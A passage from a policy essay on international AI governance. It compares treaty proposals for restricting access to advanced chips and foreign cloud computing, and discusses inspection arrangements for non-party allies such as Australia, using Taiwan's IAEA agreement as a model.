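Most proposals for this problem rely on controlling the supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would restrict outsiders' access to the most advanced chips. Rented computing gets less attention. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the one by Scher and colleagues mentions limiting outsiders' access to members' clouds, and it leaves this as an option for later.

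A seventh clause, also invented, could deal with clouds like Australia's by requiring parties to stop their companies from building, supplying or maintaining a large AI site in a state outside the treaty unless that state accepts inspections. It would give the parties some leverage, because a cloud needs new parts and software for as long as it runs. But Washington would have to threaten an ally's intelligence system to enforce it, and might well decide not to.

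An ally could also accept inspections without joining the treaty. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. They propose a similar arrangement for Taiwan under an AI treaty. Australia could do the same if it wanted to keep receiving chips but objected to the treaty as a whole. It would have to register its hardware and admit inspectors much as a party would, but on terms it had negotiated for itself.
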